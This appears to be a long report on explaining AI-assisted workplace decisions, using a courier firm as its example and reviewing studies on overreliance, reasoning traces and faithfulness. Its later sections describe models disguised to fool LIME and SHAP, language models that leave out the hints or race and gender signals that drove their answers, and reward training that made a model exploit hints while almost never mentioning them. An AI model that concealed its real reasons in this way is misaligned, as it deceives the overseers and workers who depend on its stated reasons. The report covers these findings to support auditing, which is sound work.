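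When employees felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted the machine-learning model's advice more often and made better decisions with it. They could follow the logic of the simple model, an average, so when it recommended something surprising, they invented a reason why it was wrong and overruled it. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting. According to Brown, overruling the simple model led to more empty shelves and lower sales and revenue, even when the two models performed about equally well.

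This evidence is valuable because it comes from people doing their real jobs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of understanding a model. The two models used different data, and employees knew that colleagues had helped to develop and test the complex one. In 31 interviews with 14 employees and managers, the researchers found that staff trusted the complex model partly because colleagues had been involved. The company might have got a similar result by involving the same colleagues in the simple model.

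The employees at Tapestry agreed less with the model they could understand, while Bansal and colleagues' participants agreed more with an AI that gave reasons. Experience is one plausible cause of the difference. Staff who allocate stock every week have their own theories about sales and can use them to dispute a simple formula. People judging beer reviews for a small fee have less reason to argue. In both cases, people changed how often they agreed with the AI without getting better at telling when it was right. A manager could use either study to increase agreement, but decisions would not necessarily improve.

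### When checking is easier than deciding alone

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people overrely on AI partly because checking it takes effort. If reading an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will do neither and accept the answer. In five studies with 731 participants, they used mazes to vary this effort. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. Its accuracy was usually 80%, about the same as that of people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route to the exit. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

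A highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but in the largest ones, 50 squares by 50, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze that size. A written list of the same steps ("left, up, right") was no better than the suggestion alone, because readers had to trace each step themselves. In a small additional test, the line turned blue once it had passed through a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions.

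In another of the studies, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, and the higher bonus also reduced overreliance. If the AI is wrong in one maze out of four, a person who checks every answer perfectly gains an average of a quarter of a cent per maze at the low rate and 12.5 cents at the high rate. Similarly, a supervisor with a target of 60 disputes an hour has little reason to open even a good map.

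Mazes were an unusually favourable test, because a wrong answer came with a visible fault in its explanation. Fok and Weld develop this point into a general theory, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare a useful explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle, which may take hours to find and seconds to check. With such explanations, even a poor AI can help. Suppose someone who gets 80% of answers right alone works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, and its correct answers are easy to recognise. That person accepts the AI's correct answers and solves the rest alone, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

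Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanations allowed this kind of checking. In the five tasks where they did, people and AI together beat either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. But Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations were checkable, so the pattern is less conclusive than it looks. The maze studies are better evidence that checking matters, because they changed how easy an explanation was to check and then measured the effect.

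The theory explains why feature attributions often disappoint. An attribution describes how the AI reached its answer, and an AI can reach a wrong answer for reasons that sound sensible. Suppose the software recommends refusing a correction because the courier was often late last month. That may be how it reached its recommendation, but it doesn't help the supervisor find out whether the road was closed. An AI can also give a bad reason for a correct answer, leading the person to reject the answer.

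A map of the courier's route with that day's closures would be much easier to check. If it shows a closure on the route, the supervisor can accept the correction within seconds. If it doesn't, the closure may simply be missing from the city's records, so the supervisor still has to ask the courier. Fok and Weld describe a similar limit in checking whether a maze has any route to the exit. If the AI's route goes through a wall, that route is invalid, but another may still exist. They also expect one route to be of little help in deciding which of three exits is nearest, because the reader would need to see all three routes. A supervisor choosing which of several couriers to suspend would likewise need to compare their records, even if the AI made a convincing case against one of them.

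### Why heatmaps worked at Siemens

The best workplace example of a helpful explanation comes from a Siemens electronics factory in Switzerland. For *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked workers there in 2021 to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All workers saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100 for the board they were inspecting. A comparison group saw only these, while the other workers also saw a heatmap that coloured the areas where the AI suspected a defect. The final sample was 48 workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience.

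| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Time per image | 5.01 seconds | 4.88 seconds |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards a worker rejects and the share of faultless boards the worker approves, so workers can't score well just by approving everything. The AI alone reached 95.6%, and almost three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps beat it. Workers with heatmaps were also no slower than those without.

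The improvement in catching the AI's mistakes is based on very few cases. The AI's published accuracy implies that it misjudged only five of the 200 boards, two defective and three faultless. Workers with heatmaps overruled an average of about 4.8 of these five, compared with 4.3 for workers without them. The heatmaps changed more decisions on the 195 boards that the AI judged correctly, where the average worker with heatmaps wrongly overruled about ten fewer. So the heatmaps mainly stopped people from rejecting good advice, the mistake that employees at Tapestry made with a model they understood.

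The heatmaps probably worked because a defect on a circuit board is easy to confirm. Once workers know where to look, they can compare the board with the faultless one and see whether a component is missing. Experience seems to have mattered less. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with untrained people online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, not far below the 7.7 points among factory workers.

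The same team's second experiment supports this interpretation. They asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with or without a heatmap. Those with heatmaps had a higher balanced accuracy, 83.8% against 79.1%, but found the same share of the lesions. They also overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% among radiologists who saw the score alone. These radiologists were about as experienced as the factory workers, but a faint shadow on a lung is harder to confirm than a missing component. The heatmap showed them where the AI had found something suspicious, but they still had to decide what it was. The overruling rates are based on only about five wrong predictions, so the increase in overreliance may be due to chance.

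In one of the 2026 experiments by Cohen and colleagues, people looked for the missing piece of an abstract pattern. Some saw a heatmap, which showed which parts of the pattern influenced the AI but not whether its answer completed the pattern. They did not score significantly higher than people who saw only the answer, although each group had just 20 people.

The Siemens result may not transfer directly to a production line either. Fourteen per cent of the boards were defective, far more than inspectors normally see, and people may look less carefully when defects are rare. In *Augmented intelligence*, Senoner and Feuerriegel present explanations as the key to getting factories to adopt AI, and Senoner is the chief executive of EthonAI, an AI company. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which limits how much this commercial interest could have shaped the analysis.

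### Which conditions apply to the courier

None of these experiments studied people who were the subject of an AI's decision. The courier cannot override the score of 78, but can dispute it or accept it. The equivalent of appropriate reliance would be to dispute wrong scores and accept correct ones. With that equivalence, we can use the conditions that help or harm people taking an AI's advice to predict what will help or harm couriers, though some of these predictions are safer than others.

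| Condition | Effect on advice takers | What to expect for decision subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Checking is easier than deciding alone | Helps, as in the large mazes and at Siemens | Should hold for events the worker witnessed, but not for comparisons with colleagues whose records the worker can't see |
| Being right is worth the effort | Helps, as with the higher maze bonus | Should hold where pay or shifts are at stake, unless complaints never succeed |
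| The explanation persuades but is hard to check | People follow more right and wrong advice | Likely to hold, so workers may leave wrong decisions undisputed |
| Detail distracts from an unusual case | People miss large errors | Less likely, since workers usually remember what was unusual about their own day |
| People overestimate how well they understand the model | They reject good advice | Workers can't reject the decision, but may change how they work because of a mistaken theory |

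The first prediction is the most likely to hold, because the courier was on the closed road and can check the list of 22 late deliveries faster and more reliably than a supervisor. The third is the most worrying, because the courier may still object when a supervisor trusts a bad recommendation, but there may be nobody left to object if a bad explanation persuades the courier.

The evidence applies more directly to the supervisor, and to the person who must decide on suspensions under the EU's Platform Work Directive. The courier firm should give that person the delivery records, the route and the courier's own account, with enough time to read them, and ask for a provisional decision before revealing the software's recommendation. If the recommendation differs from that decision, the software should show which delivery or record led to the difference, so that the supervisor can check it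 and decide which is right.

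## Decide whether to show the AI's full reasoning

If a language model recommends whether to correct a delivery record, the courier firm should usually give the supervisor and the courier a short reason, with the records they need to check it, and reserve the model's full written reasoning for people who investigate decisions. This is because people who see an AI's reasoning tend to follow its advice more often, even when they have important information that the AI lacks.

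### What a reasoning trace contains

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. Developers train some models to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, because this usually makes the answer more accurate. The trace may not accurately describe how the model produced the answer.

Traces can be very long. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites an average trace of over 15,000 tokens for one small model on mathematics questions, which would take about 45 minutes to read. Much of a trace can be repetition. When Felder and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 how many clips a girl sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May, checking and refining made up 65% of the steps in its trace.

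Many users never see a model's full reasoning. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary, whereas DeepSeek-R1 shows the full trace. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, add that a smaller model may write the summary, and that some products show only labels such as "planning" or "evaluating". A courier firm that rents a model may therefore have no full trace to disclose, and should check whether it can get one before promising to share it.

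Summaries can lose signs of doubt and introduce mistakes. In a calculus example from Palod and colleagues, the reasoning trace includes a warning to be cautious and a second check of the rule it relies on. Another model's summary leaves out both and describes the whole function as symmetric when only part of it is. The final answer was still right, but anyone who read only the summary would have a slightly wrong account of how to reach it.

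### When the reader has information the AI lacks

The supervisor may hear about a closed road that isn't in the software's data. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested a similar situation with 752 people who acted as hiring managers. Participants saw ten past hiring decisions and then judged new candidates, who had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience. They decided alone, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, whether they made it before or after the recommendation.

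For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two scores. For the next 20, participants also had a score for personality fit, which counted most in the formula for the correct decision. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this score. One group saw only the AI's recommendations, while the others also saw brief or extensive reasoning.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
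|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI when the person had extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups made better decisions once they knew about personality fit. But with that information, people who saw reasoning followed the AI about four more times in every 100 decisions, and their accuracy rose by two or three points less. Over 20 candidates, that is a loss of about half a correct decision. The effect is small, but it appeared even though participants had already decided for themselves and knew what the AI was missing. So asking the courier firm's supervisor for a provisional decision first may not be enough to prevent it.

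The smaller gain may partly reflect higher accuracy at the start among people who saw the AI's reasoning. Chen and colleagues calculated the gain by subtracting accuracy on the first 20 candidates from accuracy on the next 20, and they found that showing reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information. The smaller gain therefore doesn't prove that reasoning made the later decisions worse by the same amount. The higher agreement with an AI that lacked the most important score is more direct evidence of a problem.

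Length made almost no difference to agreement, but this experiment did not test a full trace. The original reasoning was too long to read in a reasonable time, so for the "extensive" version Chen and colleagues had a model condense it into three reasons supporting the final decision, written as if the AI were thinking aloud. The brief version gave only one reason. The result suggests that one supporting reason can be as persuasive as three, but it doesn't show how people would react to pages of checks and rejected ideas.

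The condensed version may also have left out useful warnings. In the published example, two past candidates had identical scores for education and experience, but the employer hired only one of them. This could have alerted a reader that something besides those scores mattered. None of the three paragraphs shown to participants mentions the conflict, which is unsurprising because the instructions asked for reasons that supported the decision.

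### Whether traces help people reject wrong answers

Palod and colleagues did use full traces, from DeepSeek-R1. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, four of which were wrong. Most participants could not solve such problems themselves. They earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. The researchers divided them into five groups of 25.

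| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 54% | 53.8% |
| Answer and full trace | 76.0% | 54% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 64.6% | 51% | 56.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues call traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether right or wrong. The figures fit that description for the one-sided argument. They don't fit it for traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones about the same. (The paper's tables differ from one another by a point or so, too little to change this pattern.)

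The study's own measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, supports the same conclusion. The share was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for those who saw traces and 40.9% for those who saw arguments for and against. Traces also tied with arguments for and against on correct judgements. The study therefore does not support the idea that full traces are worse than no explanation, at least for people who cannot check the answer another way.

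These figures are imprecise because each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The difference between two groups could easily vary by seven points by chance. The 15-point increase with traces is probably real, but the seven-point fall in wrong answers accepted when people saw arguments for and against may be due to chance. Each person also made several of the judgements, which makes the figures even less certain.

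People who thought they already knew the answer may have reacted differently. Their accuracy was 80.0% when they saw only the AI's answer, but 63.6% with a trace and 61.5% with arguments for and against. These subgroups are too small for a firm conclusion. If the pattern is real, it fits the hiring experiment, in which reasoning drew people away from what they knew. It would also be a reason for caution about showing the full reasoning to a courier who saw the road closure in person.

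A confusing trace may be useful as a warning. In 56.5% of cases, participants said the trace helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of the answers in those cases, but judged only 55.8% correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Some of the unhelpful traces presumably looked muddled because the model had gone wrong, and a fluent summary could hide that muddle from the supervisor.

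### Arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues produced both sides by asking a language model for up to 250 words on why an answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. The model therefore had to find objections even to correct answers. In the published calculus example, the objections were mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting to halve a result, rather than faults in the answer. Such a list can make people more careful without giving them any evidence about whether the answer is right.

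Whether this format or a full trace works better depends on how often the AI is right. They tied in the experiment, where half the answers were wrong. Suppose instead that the AI were right 80% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before:

- Full trace: 0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 46 = 70% correct judgements.
- Arguments for and against: 0.8 × 67.7 + 0.2 × 53 = 65% correct judgements.

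Accepting every answer would do better than either, at 80%. But this calculation treats the two kinds of mistake as equally serious and assumes that people have only the explanation to go on. The courier firm's supervisor can also look at the delivery records. Doubting a correct recommendation might take the supervisor a few minutes, while if the supervisor accepts a wrong one, the courier could lose first choice of shifts. Arguments for and against are therefore more attractive for this job than you would expect from the 65%.

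The firm should still treat the format as something to try, not a proven remedy, because Bansal and colleagues found no overall improvement when they showed people the case for a second answer. Objections would also be more useful if they came from the records of the particular delivery, which the supervisor could check.

### Neutral wording can persuade too

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking a model for a neutral explanation avoids undue influence. Its 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. They saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

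None of the explanations clearly changed accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw the neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. This increase tapered off when the wording was extremely persuasive, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. A further analysis found that much of the extra agreement came from cases where the AI was wrong. Telling a model to avoid persuasive language is sensible, but it won't necessarily stop its explanations from persuading people.

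In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found two things that did help people resist wrong answers. They asked 308 people difficult factual questions and gave them an AI's answers, with or without an explanation and links to sources.

| What accompanied the answer | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
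| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants agreed more with the wrong answers at the start because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised it for right answers and lowered it for wrong ones. The sources were real and mostly relevant, which links from an AI often are not. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants got the question right 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, compared with 24.2% if they had sources but didn't open them. The courier firm's equivalent of a source is the delivery record, and the firm should show the relevant entry on the supervisor's screen instead of putting it behind a link.

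People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. One such explanation concerned whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and a participant noticed that its population figures implied a share closer to half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations, against 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent, so differences between the questions may account for some of this gap. The result is still a good reason not to have a model edit out contradictions before a supervisor sees them.

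People may also like an adviser for its reasons even if its advice goes against their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a choice of three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. In 40% of choices, participants preferred an adviser that appealed to the value they ranked higher but recommended the option that seemed to go against it. For example, such an adviser might recommend a promotion over time with one's children because the money would help care for them. Wanting to hear another view is a good reason to choose such an adviser, but the result suggests that a courier's approval of the firm's stated reasons would be poor evidence that the courier accepts the decision.

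### Missing facts are the hardest errors to notice

Supporters of full disclosure expect readers to find mistakes in the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in an AI's reasoning about moral situations to see which ones people notice. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short description, the AI's reasoning and its verdict, then said whether the reasoning contained an error.

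| Reasoning | Share of people who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step or fact | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

People could point to a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but they could notice an omission only by thinking of something that wasn't there. Those who missed an error agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Confident wording also made people less likely to report an error. Across sound and faulty reasoning together, they reported one 40.5% of the time, compared with 50.4% when the wording was hedged.

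The researchers asked all participants directly about errors, so people reading normally might notice fewer. Some participants may also have thought a missing step was too obvious to state. But omissions were the most common fault in the reasoning the team examined from six AI models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the samples.

This matters for the disputed deliveries because a road closure missing from the records is an omission. The supervisor could read a consistent reasoning trace about delivery times and not think to ask whether the road was closed. The courier, who was there, would notice the omission if the reasoning was short enough to read.

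#### Whether a better layout helps

Structure can make a long trace easier to follow. Felder and colleagues built two interactive displays that divide a trace into phases, summarize each one and let the reader open the original text. In their test with 18 people, participants reported less effort with the displays than with the raw trace, which one participant compared to "a book without chapters". They also wrote better summaries of the model's strategy, with a median score of 1.5 out of 2 for either display and 1 for the raw trace.

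But people may not prefer the layout that best helps them find mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested six ways of presenting reasoning on 50 people. With plain step-by-step text, which did best, people found the planted error in 95.5% of faulty examples and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of sound ones. Reasoning that began with a plan was the most popular, but people located only 57.1% of its errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the sound examples.

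These examples averaged about four steps, so the result supports showing short plain text, but not a trace of thousands of words. The wording also differed between formats, and some of the gap may reflect how easy each planted error was to spot. The courier firm could reasonably start by testing a few numbered steps before paying for an elaborate display.

### The case for full disclosure

The best reason to keep full traces is to help people investigate decisions later. At Andon Market, the AI manager Luna issued warnings for lateness after losing track of its own attendance policy. If the shop had kept the traces, an investigator could have searched them for mentions of the policy at the time of each warning, evidence that an explanation written after the dismissal could not provide.

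Auditors can also compare many traces, looking for references to pregnancy or union membership, or for cases where the model accepted an excuse from one courier and refused the same excuse from another. A summary might omit this evidence. Finding it would justify further investigation, but failing to find it would not clear the firm, since a trace may not include everything that influenced the decision.

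Auditors have the time and training that couriers lack, though they will miss things too. In a survey for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine experienced users reviewed reasoning traces sometimes or often, but the researchers had recruited people who knew these models well. Auditors could use another AI to search the traces, as long as they didn't rely on it to find omissions. The six models that Park and colleagues tested caught 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions. A prompt aimed at omissions raised their detection to 90%, but it also produced false alarms on half of the sound examples.

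There is a more direct case for showing workers the full trace. A courier who receives only the reason the firm chose to give has to trust that the firm chose fairly. The trace might show that the model misread a time or considered a complaint about someone else. Palod and colleagues' results suggest that people can get something useful from a raw trace even when they lack the expertise to solve the problem themselves.

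### The case against it

The most obvious objection to showing the full reasoning is its length. A courier who must read for 45 minutes to find one mistake has little practical access to it. The CJEU has ruled that a detailed description of every step is not an intelligible explanation. A firm could also hide an embarrassing reason in a huge trace while claiming to have disclosed everything.

Lack and colleagues go further and argue that developers should actively discourage people from asking models for reasons. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system look like a human reasoner, and if people also believe it has superior knowledge, they may defer to it. Lack and colleagues did not test this in an experiment, but it is a plausible explanation of why people followed an AI that they knew was missing information. Their recommendation is too strong as a general rule, because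 workers need reasons in order to challenge decisions, and the comparison with full traces in Palod and colleagues' study found some benefit. The argument also doesn't justify withholding traces from auditors, and Lack and colleagues accept that the intermediate text is useful for improving and moderating a model's output.

Traces can also contain other people's private information. To decide whether a road was closed, a model might use several couriers' locations, a customer's complaint or a colleague's medical appointment. Under the CJEU's ruling, an authority or court can decide how much of this the worker may see, so privacy justifies restricting who reads the trace but not deleting it.

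A trace may also include ideas the model considered and dropped. Suppose it contains "the courier may be making excuses", followed by a check that finds no evidence. An auditor might want to know that the suspicion arose, but the courier might reasonably feel insulted, and could spend the whole appeal answering an accusation that played no part in the stated decision.

### What to show about the disputed deliveries

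A formula produces the courier's score, so the firm has to decide whether to show the AI's full reasoning only if it uses a language model to recommend whether to correct the four disputed deliveries.

After making a provisional decision, the supervisor could see a short note like this:

> The case for the correction is that all four deliveries crossed Mill Road between 18:00 and 19:00, and the courier reports a closure. The case against it is that the city's list shows no closure that day, and another courier crossed Mill Road on time at 17:30. The records used were the delivery times, the city's list and one other courier's route. Other couriers' routes after 18:00 were not used.

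The supervisor can see that a crossing at 17:30 doesn't rule out a closure half an hour later, and can check the later routes before deciding. The last two lines are there because people often miss omissions. The firm's ordinary software should produce them by comparing the records that the model opened with a fixed list. If the model wrote these lines itself, it might leave out a record it had already overlooked.

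The courier should get the result, the main reason and the same lists of records, without the other courier's name. A courier who reads that nobody looked at the later routes can reply that two colleagues turned back at the same barrier. Couriers can spot that gap more easily in four lines than in a full trace, and they don't need to know how the model works.

The firm should store the complete trace with the records and the final decision, so that an investigator can examine it if the courier appeals. The courier could then ask for the parts about their own deliveries, with other people's details removed. If the model's provider supplies only a summary, the firm should label it as a summary and keep the original records and instructions so that an investigator can run the case again.

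## Check that the stated reasons are the real ones

A stored reasoning trace and the short message the courier receives are useful only if they state what actually led to the decision. Researchers call the degree to which an explanation does this its faithfulness. Readers can't judge faithfulness from the text alone, because a false reason can be as clear and plausible as a true one. The customer in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case noticed a problem only because the information she received contradicted the refusal.

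An explanation can mislead in three ways. A post-hoc method, which works out reasons in a separate step after the decision, can approximate the model badly. A language model can leave out something that changed its answer. An employer can pick a flattering reason from several true ones. Rerunning the decision on altered records can expose bad approximations and omissions, but an outsider will find it much harder to prove that an employer picked its reasons selectively.

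### Attributions that hide the deciding factor

SHAP and a similar method, LIME, explain a decision by feeding the model altered versions of someone's record and seeing how the output changes. A dishonest firm can exploit the fact that many of these altered records describe people who are unlikely to exist, such as a courier who accepts every job, delivers almost none on time and has perfect ratings.

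Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built programs that based their decisions on race or gender alone when a record looked real, but used a harmless feature when it looked artificial. The explanation methods relied heavily on artificial records, so they mostly described the harmless rule. The table shows how often the disguise removed the sensitive feature from first place in the explanation.

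| Records | Feature that decided | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Crime in US communities | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% |
| German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was harder to fool. The programs that fooled it also made different decisions from the openly biased ones on 9% to 25% of real records, because they misclassified some real records as artificial. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a newer attack on LIME that gives auditors and affected people explanations drawn from different sets of altered records. These demonstrations mean that an attribution with no mention of sex or race is weak evidence that neither mattered. They don't show that employers manipulate explanations this way, which would take deliberate effort.

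### What language models leave out

Anthropic tested language models in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and checking whether the models' reasoning mentioned them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. A model given further training that rewarded answers exploiting the hints used them more but mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

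Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. When a model switched to that answer, another AI judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. It did in 69.7% of the 10,276 switches, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hints more often.

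These results look much better than Anthropic's, but the two studies are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, partly because the hints were more explicit and perhaps because the model had changed. Judging the same switches in a different way raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. The models are also older than those a firm would probably use now, so the percentages give a firm reason to test its system but can't tell it how often that system will mislead.

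Models acknowledged some kinds of hint far more often than others. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9% of those presented as a professor's opinion and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. The nearest workplace equivalents of the last two are a manager's note calling a courier unreliable and a record of last month's refusal. Either could influence a new decision without appearing in the stated reasons.

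Workers usually see the final answer, which may omit even more than the reasoning. In a rough keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Some of the gap may arise because answers to multiple-choice questions are short. Still, an investigator who compares the message a worker received with the stored trace may find a reason that the message left out.

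Training can reduce these omissions. In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small models to list the facts they would rely on before solving a problem. They then hinted at the right answer and looked at problems that a model solved only with the hint. On one set of competition mathematics problems, a mid-sized model trained this way mentioned the hint 96% of the time, compared with 49% for a similar model with ordinary training. On a set of hard science questions, the training raised the largest model's rate only from 82% to 86%. So it is worth asking for a list of facts, but the list may still be incomplete.

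### Unstated reasons in hiring

Hiring studies are closer to a manager's work, and the factors missing from the stated reasons are part of the application. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models pairs of résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. In simple tests with an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated both versions about equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

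Karvonen and Marks then examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the race or gender signal changed. Its reasoning never mentioned either as a factor, so an employer who read only the reasoning would have found nothing to investigate.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such factors. They had one language model suggest what might influence a decision and write two versions of each application, one with that factor and one without. They then counted how often the tested model's decision changed and checked whether its reasoning cited the factor. Of the seven models tested on hiring, five favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names or similar signals, usually without giving this as a reason. The effects were about three to five percentage points.

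Substitute reasons can be convincing. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that differed by one sentence about religion. Its explanation for one was that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and for the other that the same debts were acceptable because the applicant was otherwise creditworthy. Either explanation would seem reasonable to someone who had not read the other.

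This method misses some hidden factors. It found 34 of the 40 secret biases that Arcuschin and colleagues planted in a model. Some of the altered applications may also have differed in more than the intended factor, which makes the direction of the bias less certain. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each and found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed between model generations. A firm should therefore test the model and instructions it uses, and retest whenever either changes.

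### When the employer chooses the reason

An explanation can hide discrimination even if every word is true. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender who tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations with the fewest changes, but gives her the one with two because the other would reveal the discrimination.

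Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher by the criterion the provider really uses. To see whether an auditor could detect this, they simulated a provider that avoided explanations involving sex, relationship or marital status while claiming to choose those with the fewest changes. The auditor, who had the code and the data, found nothing after checking ten people, but after checking 100 found eight for whom an explanation with fewer changes existed.

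Auditors usually have less access than this. In further tests, random differences between runs of the same method often affected the explanations more than the deliberate concealment did. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the provider that hid sensitive features gave explanations with fewer changes on average. Rerunning the provider's method can confirm that it produces the reported explanation, but can't show whether the provider tried other methods first and discarded the results.

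Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the procedure in advance, including any random settings. The courier firm could commit to reporting the smallest sufficient change in each rate and give its workers' representatives the program that calculates it. That would stop the firm from naming whichever rate suited it, but the firm would still have to test separately whether a courier's home district mattered.

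### Four checks on the stated reasons

Suppose the courier firm replaces its formula with a language model that reads each courier's three rates, delivery records and profile, and decides who chooses shifts first. When the model turns a courier down, it writes a message stating an on-time rate that would have been high enough.

#### Change the factor that the message names

The firm takes 50 refusals at random, raises the on-time rate to the level in the message and leaves everything else the same. It reruns each decision in a fresh session so the earlier answer can't influence the new one. The decision flips in 41 cases, so the advice worked 82% of the time. With only 50 cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 90%.

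In the other nine cases, a courier who did exactly what the message suggested would still have been refused. The firm can look for the cause by rerunning the same altered record and then raising the on-time rate further. It might find the following.

| What happens | Cases | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The same altered record succeeds on a second run | 1 | The decision varies by chance |
| The decision flips at a higher on-time rate | 5 | The message named too low a level |
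| The model refuses even at an on-time rate of 100 | 3 | Something else prevents first choice |

The three refusals at 100 need the closest attention, but the firm should check its own test first. If it raised the rate to 100 but left 22 late deliveries in the record, it gave the model contradictory information and would have to change those entries too.

Some of the 41 successes may also be due to chance. To find out, the firm should rerun the 50 original records unchanged. If four of them flip anyway, raising the on-time rate accounts for only about 37 of the 41.

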